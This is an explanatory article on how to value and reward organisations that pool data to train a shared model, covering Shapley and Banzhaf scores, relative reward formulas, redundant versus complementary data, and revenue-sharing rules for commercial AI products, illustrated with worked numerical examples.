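# Dividing Rewards Among Data Contributors in Collaborative Machine Learning

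## Pooled data and the value of each contribution

In collaborative machine learning, several organisations contribute data to train one model. These contributors may be hospitals, banks or drug companies, and each usually has too little data, or data that is too narrow, to train a good model alone. Once the model is trained, someone has to decide what each contributor receives, such as money or a copy of the model, and whether it has to pay anything. That decision depends on how much each contribution was worth, which is hard to estimate.

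A hospital with few patients sees few cases of any one disease, so it has a reason to pool data with hospitals that have the cases it lacks. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, along with banks that want to detect fraud better than they can with their own transactions alone. Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). But data costs money to collect, and a firm that shares it may lose an advantage over its rivals. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that contributors are not altruistic and share data only if they expect something in return.

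Most proposals rely on a mediator, a trusted party that trains the model, values the data and distributes the rewards. A commercial data-sharing platform could fill this role. Contributors need to trust the mediator because they cannot check its calculations without seeing one another's data.

Federated learning lets contributors train a shared model without copying their records to one place. Each owner keeps its raw data and sends only updates to the model. In federated averaging, a popular version, a server sends out the current model parameters, each selected contributor runs a few steps of training on its own records and returns the changed parameters, and the server combines them and starts another round. An update cannot hold more information than the records behind it, which reduces privacy concerns but does not remove them. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros,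 2026) lists privacy among the risks, along with operational complexity and unexpected imbalances in the model's accuracy. Canada nevertheless funds 14 projects with 55 partners that use federated health data (ICT&health, *Canada builds national health data network for AI*, 2026). Valuing data is simpler when the raw records are pooled, because a mediator that holds them can retrain on any combination, while a federated mediator must ask the contributors to take part each time.

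### Putting a number on a pooled data set

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ contributors. A coalition $C$ is any subset of $N$, including the empty set and $N$ itself, and its value $v(C)$ measures how good a model its members' data produces. The empty coalition has value zero, so an accuracy score must be measured as the improvement over an untrained model. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, stress that a data set's value always depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data. For example, the same patient records may become more or less useful if the task changes from predicting whether a patient will get heart disease to predicting at what age.

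The obvious measure is accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of examples that no one trains on (often called a validation set). The contributors have to agree on those examples, but they may have good reasons to disagree. Sim and colleagues (2020) give the example of two private hospitals that pool data on diabetes, one of which mainly wants accurate predictions for women and the other for young patients. The mix of patients in the test set then affects whose data looks better.

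Real registries show a mild version of the problem. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian records to predict which patients would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. The Danish model scored higher than the Norwegian model on Danish patients (0.806 to 0.784) but lower on Norwegian patients (0.791 to 0.802). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the change in order may be noise, but a mediator who had to pay contributors would still have to act on numbers like these. The federated model did not beat either country's own model on that country's patients.

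The contributors need to agree on what counts as a good prediction, as well as on the test patients. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, scored individual training examples once by plain accuracy and once by F1, a metric that balances missed cases against false alarms. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings, which runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). With Shapley values, a scoring rule explained below, the correlation was 0.95 on the Breast data set and −0.47 on the Credit data set. Credit examples that ranked high under accuracy therefore tended to rank low under F1, and the task itself does not determine which metric is right.

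Noise in the test set can also affect contributors' scores. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test examples alone, as a mediator might do to protect the people in them. The scores of the training examples shrank toward zero, and fewer of them were positive. Nobody's share would change if every score shrank by the same factor, but shares can change when a score drops from positive to negative. The experiments used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new example based on the most similar training examples, so a small shift in a test example can move the credit to different training data. Other kinds of model may be less sensitive to this noise.

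Sim and colleagues' 2020 proposal avoids the test set altogether. It measures how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, written $\theta$:

$$v(C)=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid D_C).$$

This quantity is the information gain, where $D_C$ is the coalition's pooled data and $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which the mediator computes before and after training. It requires a different sort of agreement, since the contributors must settle on a Bayesian model, a prior (the probabilities they give to parameter values before seeing any data), and how each data set relates to the parameters. Sim, Fan and colleagues suggest that the contributors could base these choices on historical or public data, or choose the prior by majority vote.

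Information gain has convenient mathematics. Extra data never lowers it, and if the data sets are independent of one another once the parameters are known, a contributor's data adds less to a large coalition than to a small one inside it. Its weakness is that it measures how sure the model is, with no check on whether the model is right, so a contributor can raise it by submitting the same records several times. Sim, Zhang and colleagues themselves say that accuracy would be the better measure in the unlikely event that everyone could agree on a test set. (A test set that the mediator keeps hidden is a further option, with advantages for honesty.)

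### Scoring one contributor

A contributor's marginal contribution to a coalition is the rise in value when its data comes in:

$$v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C).$$

The trouble is that the answer depends on who is already there. One could start from the empty coalition, which gives the standalone value $v(\{i\})$. Or one could start from everybody else, which gives the leave-one-out value,

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

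the loss in quality if contributor $i$ walked out at the end.

Suppose two hospitals' data are worth $v(1)=7$ and $v(2)=5$ separately and $v(1,2)=8$ together. The standalone values add up to 12, well above the joint value available to divide, so the data evidently overlap a good deal. The leave-one-out values are $8-5=3$ for hospital 1 and $8-7=1$ for hospital 2. These add up to only 4, which leaves half of the joint value unassigned. This shortfall grows with the overlap. If the hospitals held identical records, each would have a leave-one-out value of zero because either could leave without loss, even though there would be no model if both left.

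The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids picking a starting point. It averages a contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could join:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl[v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(S_{\pi,i})\Bigr],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the group that joined before $i$. Two hospitals can join in only two orders:

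| Order of joining | Hospital 1 adds | Hospital 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 7 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 |

The scores of 5 and 3 add up to 8, the value of the pooled data. The overlap between the data sets is $7+5-8=4$. The Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each hospital's standalone value, while leave-one-out subtracts all of it from each.

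With more contributors, the averaging starts to separate original data from redundant data. Sim, Fan and colleagues give a synthetic case in which one contributor held 400 records, another held 300 different ones, and a third held 250 that were all among the first contributor's 400. On their own, the 250 redundant records were valued slightly higher than the 300 original ones, at 0.1346 against 0.1306. But adding the redundant records to the 400 raised the combined value only to 0.1469, while adding the original ones raised it to 0.1647. The Shapley values more sensibly ranked the original data higher, at 0.049 against 0.042 for the redundant data.

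The main argument for the Shapley value is a theorem showing that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full group. Symmetry gives equal scores to two contributors who would add the same amount to every coalition. A third axiom gives a score of zero to a contributor that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity means that when the measure of quality is a sum of parts, each contributor's score is the sum of its scores on the parts. Ghorbani and Zou explain linearity using a test set of patients. Performance on the set is a sum over the patients, so a hospital's score for the whole set should equal the sum of its scores for each patient.

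Ghorbani and Zou applied this rule to training data and called it Data Shapley. In one of their 2019 experiments, they valued 22 British health centres by how much each centre's patients helped a model predict cancer. For colon cancer, Nottingham's score was clearly negative, meaning that adding its patients made the model worse on average. They suspect that the centre's patients were unusual. Across all the data, diagnosed patients were older than healthy ones, but in Nottingham the two groups' ages did not differ significantly. Under information gain, no centre could have scored below zero, because extra data never lowers that measure. Whether a contributor can owe something for bad data therefore depends on which measure the parties chose before computing the scores.

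Without the efficiency axiom, the Shapley value is no longer the only candidate. Ghorbani and Zou state that the other three conditions fix the formula up to a constant, but that is too strong. A whole family of rules satisfies them, the semivalues:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_{|C|}\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr],\qquad w_c\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{c}w_c=1.$$

The weights $w_c$ depend only on the size $c$ of the coalition. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight, $1/n$, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size. The Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia's *Data Banzhaf* (2022) applies to training data, gives every coalition the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. For a contributor with two partners, the Banzhaf value gives a weight of $1/4$ to each of the four possible coalitions. The Shapley value gives $1/3$ to the empty coalition, $1/6$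 to each partner alone and $1/3$ to the pair.

Kwon and Zou's *Beta Shapley* (2021) argues that efficiency can be given up because many uses need only a ranking. Removing the worst data, for example, requires knowing which data scores lowest, and doubling every score doesn't change that. Semivalues without efficiency can also be steadier when the performance metric changes. On the credit data where accuracy and F1 produced nearly opposed Shapley rankings, Tamine and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the two Banzhaf rankings, although on another data set, Pol, the correlation was lower for Banzhaf than for Shapley (0.40 against 0.67). A mediator who uses Banzhaf values to divide a fixed sum has to rescale them so that they add up to that sum.

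### The cost of an exact answer

An exact Shapley value requires $v(C)$ for all $2^n$ coalitions. Each new contributor doubles the number, because every existing coalition can be formed with or without the newcomer. Three contributors make 8 coalitions, ten make 1,024, and twenty make more than a million, and the mediator must in general train and test a model for each. This is manageable for a handful of hospitals, but for larger groups the mediator usually estimates the values by sampling. Ghorbani and Zou's procedure draws a random order, adds the contributors' data one at a time, records each change in the score, and averages over many such orders. It skips the rest of an order once the score is close to that of the full data set, since the remaining data would add almost nothing. Sim, Fan and colleagues cite estimators that need a number of samples proportional to only $n\log n$.

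For very large groups there may be a shortcut. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that under certain conditions a contributor's Shapley value approaches

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{m_i}{\bar m}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\Bigr),$$

where $m_i$ is the number of records that the contributor holds, $\bar m$ is the average among the others, and $c_i$ measures how far its data differs from theirs in a direction that improves the model. Roughly, then, size times useful difference. The proof assumes that the other contributors are independent draws from one population and that $v$ changes smoothly with the data, which suits thousands of retailers better than four hospitals.

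More computing power would not solve every problem, because the formulas require values for coalitions on which nobody would train a real model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, consider an ordinary regression with 1,000 records and 100 input variables. The regression has no unique solution for coalitions of fewer than 100 records, so the analyst must choose how to value them, perhaps by modifying the regression or by treating them as worthless. This choice does not affect the final model, but it can shift credit from one record to another. The problem should be milder when the contributors are whole organisations, because the coalitions are larger, but it would still affect a clinic with 60 patients.

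### From scores to rewards

"Value" in this literature can refer to a measure of the data, a contributor's score, or a contributor's reward. The data are measured by the coalition values $v(C)$. These are used to calculate a single score for each contributor, such as a Shapley value, and the scores determine what each contributor receives. In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) write the reward as a separate function, $R_i(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n)$, which may distribute revenue or models of differing quality. They assume that a contributor's reward rises with their own score and falls with the sum of the others' scores.

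The scores of 5 and 3 measure contributions to model quality, so a separate step must turn them into rewards. This step is easy to overlook because efficiency makes the scores add up to the total of 8, as shares of money would. The same scores are compatible with giving hospital 1 five eighths of the revenue, giving it a better model than hospital 2 gets, or giving both the same model and having hospital 2 pay hospital 1. The choice also affects the earlier steps, because a hospital that knows how its score will turn into income has a reason to care which records it and the others put into the pool.

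## What it means for a reward to fall with other contributors' value

The rewards that Zheng and colleagues assume depend on a contributor's own data value, $\phi_i$, and on the sum of everyone else's:

$$\phi_{-i}=\sum_{j\neq i}\phi_j.$$

A reward $R_i$ that rises with $\phi_i$ and falls with $\phi_{-i}$ is a relative reward. A contributor who cares only about its reward will try to maximize its own value and minimize the others' total.

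Zheng and colleagues take this assumption from earlier papers on data markets and profit sharing, and they offer two formulas that fit it. In the balanced reward, each contributor's payment depends on how far its score lies above or below the average. If each of the $n$ contributors supplies one block of data, and $V=\phi_i+\phi_{-i}$ is the total value, the formula is

$$R_i=n\phi_i-V=(n-1)\phi_i-\phi_{-i}.$$

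Suppose one contributor has a score of 30 and its only rival has 20. The first receives $2\times30-50=10$ and the rival pays 10. If the rival's score rises to 30, neither pays anything. The rewards always add up to zero, so one contributor can gain only if the other loses. Both halves of the assumption hold for any scores.

The other formula is proportional sharing, which pays contributor $i$ the fraction $\phi_i/V$ of a revenue pool. Zheng and colleagues describe it as the usual choice in the literature. It certainly gives a relative reward if the pool always holds the same amount of money. But better data may make the model easier to sell, so the pool should be written as $P(V)$, an amount that can change with total value:

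$$R_i=\phi_i\,\frac{P(V)}{V}.$$

### A contributor's own value

The claim that a reward rises with a contributor's own value is fairly safe. If the score of 30 rises to 40 while the rival stays at 20, the contributor's reward from a fixed pool of 100 rises from 60 to 66.7, and it would rise further if the pool grew with the model. As long as all scores are positive and the pool does not shrink when the model improves, a higher score brings a higher reward.

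However, the gain can be very small. A contributor that already holds 90 of 100 units of value receives 90 from the same fixed pool. Adding another 10 units raises its reward only to 90.9, because it was already receiving most of the money. A cap on rewards can remove the gain completely. Sim, Fan and colleagues consider a mediator that limits each contributor's reward, and a contributor at the limit earns nothing more from better data.

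Negative scores cause a different problem. If one contributor scores 30 and the other scores −20, the total value is 10, and the formula gives the first contributor three times the pool. With a pool of 100, the first would receive 300, and the second would have to pay 200 of it. A mediator that measures value by accuracy can get negative scores, so it needs a rule for handling them before it divides any money.

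### Other contributors' value and the size of the pool

The second half of the assumption is less secure. Hold $\phi_i$ constant and let the others' value rise. The ratio $P(V)/V$ is the amount of money that each unit of value earns, so the contributor's reward falls exactly when this ratio falls. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial\phi_{-i}}=\frac{\phi_i P(V)}{V^2}\,(\varepsilon-1),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{V\,P'(V)}{P(V)}.$$

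Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the pool, roughly the percentage by which the pool grows when total value grows by 1%. As others' value rises, the reward falls if $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, stays the same if $\varepsilon$ equals 1, and rises if $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1.

The table shows the reward under four pool rules for the contributor with a score of 30 when its rival's score rises from 20 to 30, which raises total value from 50 to 60. Every rule starts with a pool of 100, so the contributor's reward is 60 before the change.

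| Pool rule | Elasticity | Pool after the change | Contributor's reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| $100\sqrt{V/50}$ | 0.5 | 109.5 | 54.8 |
| $2V$ | 1 | 120 | 60 |
| $V^2/25$ | 2 | 144 | 72 |

Under the square-root rule, a contributor's reward can fall even when the pool grows. The rival's data adds 9.5 to the pool, but the contributor's share drops from 60% to 50%, so its reward falls by 5.2.

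Even when revenue from customers is proportional to value, fixed costs and subsidies can also affect whether a rival's improvement raises or lowers a contributor's reward. Suppose customers pay 4 for each unit of value, and running the model costs 100 however good it is. The pool is then $4V-100$, which rises from 100 to 140 when the rival improves, so the contributor's reward rises from 60 to 70. If the pool instead consists of a fixed grant of 50 plus 1 from customers for each unit of value, it grows only from 100 to 110, and the reward falls from 60 to 55.

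Another contributor's data can raise a participant's reward at one stage of a collaboration and lower it at another. If nobody will buy a diagnostic model until it reaches some minimum accuracy, a rival whose data lifts it past that point creates revenue for everyone to share. Once most of the likely buyers have bought the model, further improvements may bring in little more revenue, and the same rival's next batch of records will mostly reduce everyone else's share.

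When the pool is fixed, small contributors lose the largest fraction of their reward as the others' value rises. If the others' combined value rises by 10%, a contributor that held 2% of the total value loses about 8.9% of its reward, while one that held 90% loses about 1%.

### Substitutes and complements

So far the contributor's own score has stayed at 30. But a Shapley value depends on everyone's data, so a rival can also change the score itself. For two contributors, the formula can be rearranged as

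$$\phi_1=v(1)+\tfrac12\bigl[v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the value of the pooled data minus the sum of the standalone values. The rival's presence lowers contributor 1's score below its standalone value when the data are substitutes, because the bracket is negative, and raises it above that value when they are complements, because the bracket is positive.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less to someone making a decision who already has more of the others, and complements if each is worth more. In their example, a commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes because they give much of the same warning. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) are complements because each alone is only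 loosely related to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

They also give two minimal cases where the effect on the Shapley value is easy to calculate. The task is to guess a random bit, 0 or 1, and a correct guess scores one point. Guessing without data scores half a point on average, so data that reveals the bit adds half a point.

Two contributors are substitutes if, for example, both hold a copy of the bit. One copy is worth 0.5, and so are both together. Each contributor's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, so adding the second contributor halves the first one's score. The contributors are complements if, for example, each holds its own random bit and the answer is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. Either bit alone is worth nothing, but the pair reveals the answer. Each contributor's Shapley value is again 0.25, but here adding the second contributor raises the first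 one's score from zero.

This effect is separate from the growth of the pool, and the two can be added together. For small changes under proportional sharing,

$$\%\,\text{change in }R_i\;\approx\;\%\,\text{change in }\phi_i\;+\;(\varepsilon-1)\times\%\,\text{change in }V.$$

In the two-hospital example, the data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, giving Shapley values of 5 and 3. If hospital 2 collects more records, raising its standalone value to 6 and the pooled value to 8.4, its Shapley value rises to 3.7. Hospital 1's falls to 4.7, although its own data haven't changed. If the reward pool grows in proportion to the pooled value, hospital 1's reward falls by 6%, the same as its Shapley value. If the reward pool is fixed, its reward falls by about 10.5%. Hospital 1 would gain from its partner's extra records only if the elasticity of the reward pool with respect to the pooled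 value exceeded roughly 2.3.

The two effects can also work against each other. In the example with scores of 30 and 20, the pooled value might rise by 10 while neither standalone value changes, because new records on one side fit well with those on the other. The Shapley value splits the improvement equally, so the scores become 35 and 25. A pool of $2V$ then pays the larger contributor 70 instead of 60, but a fixed pool of 100 pays it 58.3 instead of 60, even though its data has become more valuable.

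### How common substitutes are

Substitutes are probably the more common case when contributors hold similar records. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) treats diminishing returns to training data as a natural property of information, since a new record is more likely to repeat something already in a large dataset. *Beta Shapley* shows that if quality is measured by how well the model predicts (its log-likelihood), then under mild conditions the contribution of one more record shrinks at least as fast as $1/|S|^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of existing records.

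*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) treats the usual scores together as averages of marginal contributions. If returns diminish, so that those contributions shrink as coalitions grow, a newcomer can only lower the existing contributors' scores or leave them unchanged. Sim, Fan and colleagues found that a contributor's score responded less to other people's data when the mediator gave small coalitions more weight in the average. At the extreme, a score that counts only the empty coalition is the contributor's standalone value, which other contributors cannot affect.

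The experiments also show the effect in trained models. Three contributors pooled data for each of three tasks: fitting a regression to synthetic data, predicting heart disease, and predicting a power plant's output. When one contributor withheld half its data or added errors to its recorded outcomes, the other two contributors' Shapley values rose because the model depended more on their records. But the contributors in these experiments held random portions of one data set, or draws from one formula, so their data overlapped by design. Data from hospitals in different countries might overlap much less.

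The mediator's measure of quality can also rule out complements before anyone submits data. In a synthetic experiment by Sim, Zhang and colleagues, two contributors covered opposite halves of the range of one input variable. Sim, Zhang and colleagues describe the two contributors' data as highly valuable to each other, and their Shapley values were 29.24 and 30.78, not far below the 34.57 of a third contributor who covered the whole range. But the experiment measured value by information gain, under the independence condition that gives it diminishing returns, so a partner's data could lower a contributor's Shapley value or leave it unchanged, but not raise it.

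Whether two data sets are substitutes or complements also depends on the task. Chen and Waggoner combine their two minimal cases into one problem with two questions. Either contributor's data is enough to answer the first question, but the second requires both. If the first question is worth three points and the second is worth one, each data set adds 1.5 points alone and only 0.5 when added second, so the two are substitutes. If the points are reversed, each adds 0.5 alone and 1.5 when added second, so they are complements. Chen and Waggoner also show that, apart from trivial cases, no pieces of information are substitutes for every decision. A mediator therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether one contributor's records will lower another's score.

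### Lower pay for redundant data

Many researchers want a score to fall when other people supply the same data. Sim, Xu and Low's (2022) survey, *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, lists dependence on others' data as a property that a valuation method should have. They describe three owners, one of whom adds a copy of a second owner's data to its own. The third owner's value should then rise relative to the second's, because the second's data has become redundant. They add that unique data can deserve a higher value than data that trains a better model on its own. The synthetic case of 250 redundant and 300 original records is an example.

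Sim, Fan and colleagues make the same argument about rewards, that a contributor should receive less if its data resembles what others have brought. This is a good reason to lower a contributor's score when a rival's data overlaps with its own, but no reason to reduce its reward when a rival brings something new.

Monotonicity, one of Sim, Fan and colleagues' own fairness conditions, requires that a contributor's reward not fall if the contributor adds at least as much to every coalition as before. Suppose two contributors hold data sets worth 30 and 20 that do not overlap, so the combined data is worth 50, and the second contributor then collects entirely new data worth another 10. The first contributor still adds 30 to every coalition, so its Shapley value stays at 30, which satisfies the condition. However, its payment from a fixed pool falls from 60 to 50, even though the condition requires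 that it not fall. The redundancy argument therefore supports using the Shapley value as a score, but not basing a relative reward on that score.

### Raising one's own score and lowering the others'

A selfish contributor's two aims can come to the same thing under the efficiency axiom, which requires that

$$\phi_i+\phi_{-i}=v(N).$$

If $v(N)$ does not change, every unit that one contributor gains must come from the others. With two contributors, the Shapley values are

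$$\phi_1=\tfrac12v(1,2)+\tfrac12v(1)-\tfrac12v(2),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12v(1,2)-\tfrac12v(1)+\tfrac12v(2).$$

Raising $v(1)$ by 2 moves one unit of score from contributor 2 to contributor 1, while raising $v(1,2)$ by 2 gives each of them one more unit. The condition about the full group is therefore essential, because a contributor who improves the joint model can raise both scores.

The Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley do not satisfy efficiency, and the two aims can differ under them even when $v(N)$ is constant. For example, suppose there are three contributors and $v(1,2)$ rises by 6 while every other coalition value stays the same, perhaps because the training run for that pair went unusually well. Beta Shapley has two parameters that shift weight between small and large coalitions. With the parameters set to 4 and 1, it weights a contributor's marginal contribution by $2/3$ for joining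 the empty coalition, $2/15$ for joining each of the other two contributors alone and $1/15$ for joining both.

| Score | Contributor 1 | Contributor 2 | Contributor 3 | Total for 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Banzhaf | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Contributor 1's gain equals the others' combined loss under the Shapley value, while under the Banzhaf value contributor 1 gains and the others' total stays the same. Under Beta Shapley both rise, so contributor 1's reward can fall even though its score has risen. If contributor 1 began with 8 units and the others with 2, its share of a fixed pool would drop from 80% to 78.6%. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues' attack, in which a contributor misreports during valuation, alters a coalition's value only when this raises the attacker's score without raising the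 others' total.

The problem extends beyond these two scores. *Beta Shapley* proves that any two semivalues with the same total for every possible set of coalition values must be identical. The Shapley value's total is always $v(N)$, so under every other semivalue, one contributor's gain can differ from the others' loss.

Whether this matters depends on how the mediator uses the scores. Sim, Xu and Low point out that efficiency is important when $v(N)$ is the revenue to distribute. Scores that add up to less would leave some revenue undistributed, and scores that add up to more would require outside money. If the mediator instead rescales the scores to divide a fixed sum, a larger share for one contributor again means a smaller share for the rest. But the survey notes that the Banzhaf value loses additivity when rescaled this way, so the mediator could no longer score contributors on two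 test sets separately and add the results.

### Arguments for and against the general assumption

One argument for the assumption is that mediators rarely have unlimited money. Sim, Fan and colleagues note that a mediator may have only the model's profits to distribute, and that when the reward is the model itself, its performance has a ceiling. If the mediator spends all of a fixed budget, one contributor can receive more only if another receives less.

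A mediator with a limited budget can still avoid paying in shares by announcing a price per unit of score before anyone submits data. A rival then affects a contributor's payment only by changing that contributor's score. Sim, Fan and colleagues propose this kind of scaling factor for another reason, because their proof that honesty is in a contributor's interest fails if the factor depends on what the contributors submit. The mediator risks leaving part of the budget unspent if it sets the price too low, and exceeding the budget if it sets the price too high.

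Sim, Fan and colleagues mention that a mediator may use data only from the contributors with the highest scores, in which case a rival's higher score can push a contributor off the list. This is another argument for having a reward fall as other contributors' value rises, but it doesn't support using the sum of their values, because a ranking depends on individual scores. A contributor with a score of 30 ranks first against two rivals with 20 each but second against rivals with 35 and 5, although both pairs add up to 40.

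The clearest objection is that some rewards can be copied freely. Sim, Zhang and colleagues point out that a mediator can give the same model to every contributor, so the rewards can add up to more than the value of the pooled data. The two hospitals could each receive the full model, worth 8. Hospital 2's data would then raise the value of hospital 1's model from 7 to 8, and any further improvement in that data would raise it again.

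A defender of the assumption can reply that the mediator may hand out weaker copies to those who contributed less. This restores the comparison, but it does not necessarily restore a relative reward. In one version of Sim, Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the top scorer receives the full model, and everyone else's model is worth less in proportion to their scores. With non-overlapping data worth 30, 20 and 10, the three models are worth 60, 40 and 20. If the third contributor's data improves from 10 to 15, the full model is worth 65 and the second contributor's model rises from 40 to 43.3. The others' total value has gone up, and so has the second contributor's reward. (If the contributors sell to the same customers, a rival's better model may still cost them money.)

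Growing revenue is only a limited objection, because the pool has to grow faster than total value before a rival's improvement helps a contributor whose own score is unchanged. It has to grow faster still if the rival's data is a substitute. Complementary data can overcome this, but complementarity seems most likely when contributors hold different facts about the same cases, such as temperature and dew point. Zheng and colleagues work mainly with contributors who record the same features about different cases, where overlap seems more likely, although they say their results extend to the other arrangement.

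Timing explains much of the disagreement. In Zheng and colleagues' setting, the contributors train the full model before the mediator values their data. By then a contributor can no longer change the final model and can only influence how the mediator divides the credit, so it is reasonable to treat the pool as fixed. But when a hospital is still deciding whether to collect more records or invite a new partner, its decision can change the model, the pool and the scores, so it cannot assume that a partner with better data will reduce its reward.

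## Sharing the revenue of a commercialised model

Once a model is on sale, the size of the revenue pool depends on what customers pay and how much of it the operator keeps. The operator is the company that runs the model and collects the money, and it may also be the mediator that values the data. Before it pays anyone, it has to decide which income counts, what to deduct, how to score the contributors and how often to repeat the calculation. Most division rules fit one formula:

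$$R_i=\beta\,(G-K)\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

Here $G$ is the eligible income, $K$ is the cost that the operator deducts first, and $\beta$ is the contributors' share of the remainder, so the operator keeps $1-\beta$ of it. The score $s_i$ can be a Shapley value or a count of records or uses.

### What goes into the pool

To judge a percentage share, contributors need to know what it is a percentage of. If a model earns 1,000 and costs 400 to run, 80% of the income is 800, while 80% of what remains after costs is 480. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a subscription that shares revenue with publishers. According to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025), publishers were to receive 80% of the Comet Plus fees. According to Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*, the pool also includes revenue from Perplexity's Pro and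 Max subscriptions. Both accounts give the same percentage, but the pools they describe could differ greatly in size.

Deducting costs first also moves risk to the contributors. In *Cost-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Coordination for Model Markets*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a market in which a broker combines several firms' models into one service. The broker subtracts its fee and the models' expected running costs from the customer's price, and the models' owners divide the rest. With a price of 100, a fee of 10 and running costs of 30, the owners divide 60. If running costs rise to 45 and the price stays the same, they divide 45. If the owners received a fixed percentage of the price instead, the broker would bear that loss.

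Operators usually choose $\beta$ themselves. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the example of ProRata, a company that attributes AI search answers to their sources and shares revenue with them 50/50. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating $\beta$ instead. It adds the developer to the Shapley calculation as one more party and gives every coalition without the developer a value of zero.

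Take the two hospitals whose data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. With a developer there are three parties and six orders of joining. The developer adds nothing when it comes first, 7 or 5 when it follows one hospital, and 8 when it follows both. Its average is

$$\frac{0+0+7+5+8+8}{6}\approx 4.67,$$

which is 58% of the total, so $\beta$ is 42%. If the hospitals' data did not overlap at all, the developer would get exactly half. If each data set were useless without the other, it would get a third. And if ten hospitals held identical records, it would get ten elevenths, because any one of them could supply what the model needs. Under this rule, then, overlapping data costs the contributors money as a group, besides changing how they divide it. The rule also treats the developer as irreplaceable, which is generous if other companies could train the same model.

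### Four ways to divide it

Suppose A holds 400 records, B holds 300 different ones, and C holds copies of 250 of A's records. Each distinct record adds one unit of value and copies add nothing, so the combined data is worth 700. The revenue set aside for contributors is also 700. The Shapley value splits the credit for the shared records equally between A and C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | B before C joined |
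|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 233 | 233 | 233 | 700 | 350 |
| By number of records | 295 | 221 | 184 | 700 | 300 |
| By Shapley value | 275 | 300 | 125 | 700 | 300 |
| 1 per record used | 400 | 300 | 250 | 950 | 300 |

C copied A's records, so it adds nothing to the model. Yet when C joins, B loses a third of its income under an equal split and about a quarter under a split by data volume. With Shapley values, the money paid to C comes entirely from A's share.

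The simple rules have practical advantages. An equal split requires no valuation, and anyone can check a count of records. Payment per use needs a log of uses, which is easy to keep when a model looks up documents while answering a question, but much harder when training has blended the records into the model's parameters. With a price per use, C's arrival doesn't reduce what A and B receive, but the operator now owes 950, and customers may not pay that much. Ye and Yoganarasimhan object that these simple rules pay for visibility, volume or access, regardless of how much the data adds to the result.

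The difference is clearest with harmful data. Equal splits, record counts and use counts are never negative, so data that makes the model worse earns as much as data that improves it. Wang and colleagues replace negative Shapley values with zero before calculating the shares. With Shapley values of 30, 20 and −10, the shares would be 75%, 50% and −25% without this adjustment, and are 60%, 40% and 0% with it. The third contributor then owes nothing, so the other two share 100% of the revenue instead of 125%.

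If a document has a negative score on a question, Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest removing it from the set that the model uses for that question. This should improve the answer, but the remaining documents may then need new scores. They also point out that an occasional negative score can simply offset the same document's positive scores on other questions. Contributors with erratic data would prefer that the operator set each negative score to zero before adding, because a document that scores 3 on one question and −1 on another would then have a total of 3 instead of 2.

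### Whose money the contributors share

Suppose two subscribers pay 10 each, and the operator keeps nothing. One makes 10 queries that use only contributor A's data, and the other makes 90 that use only contributor B's. If the operator pools the fees and divides them by usage, A gets 2 and B gets 18. If it divides each subscriber's fee separately, A and B get 10 each.

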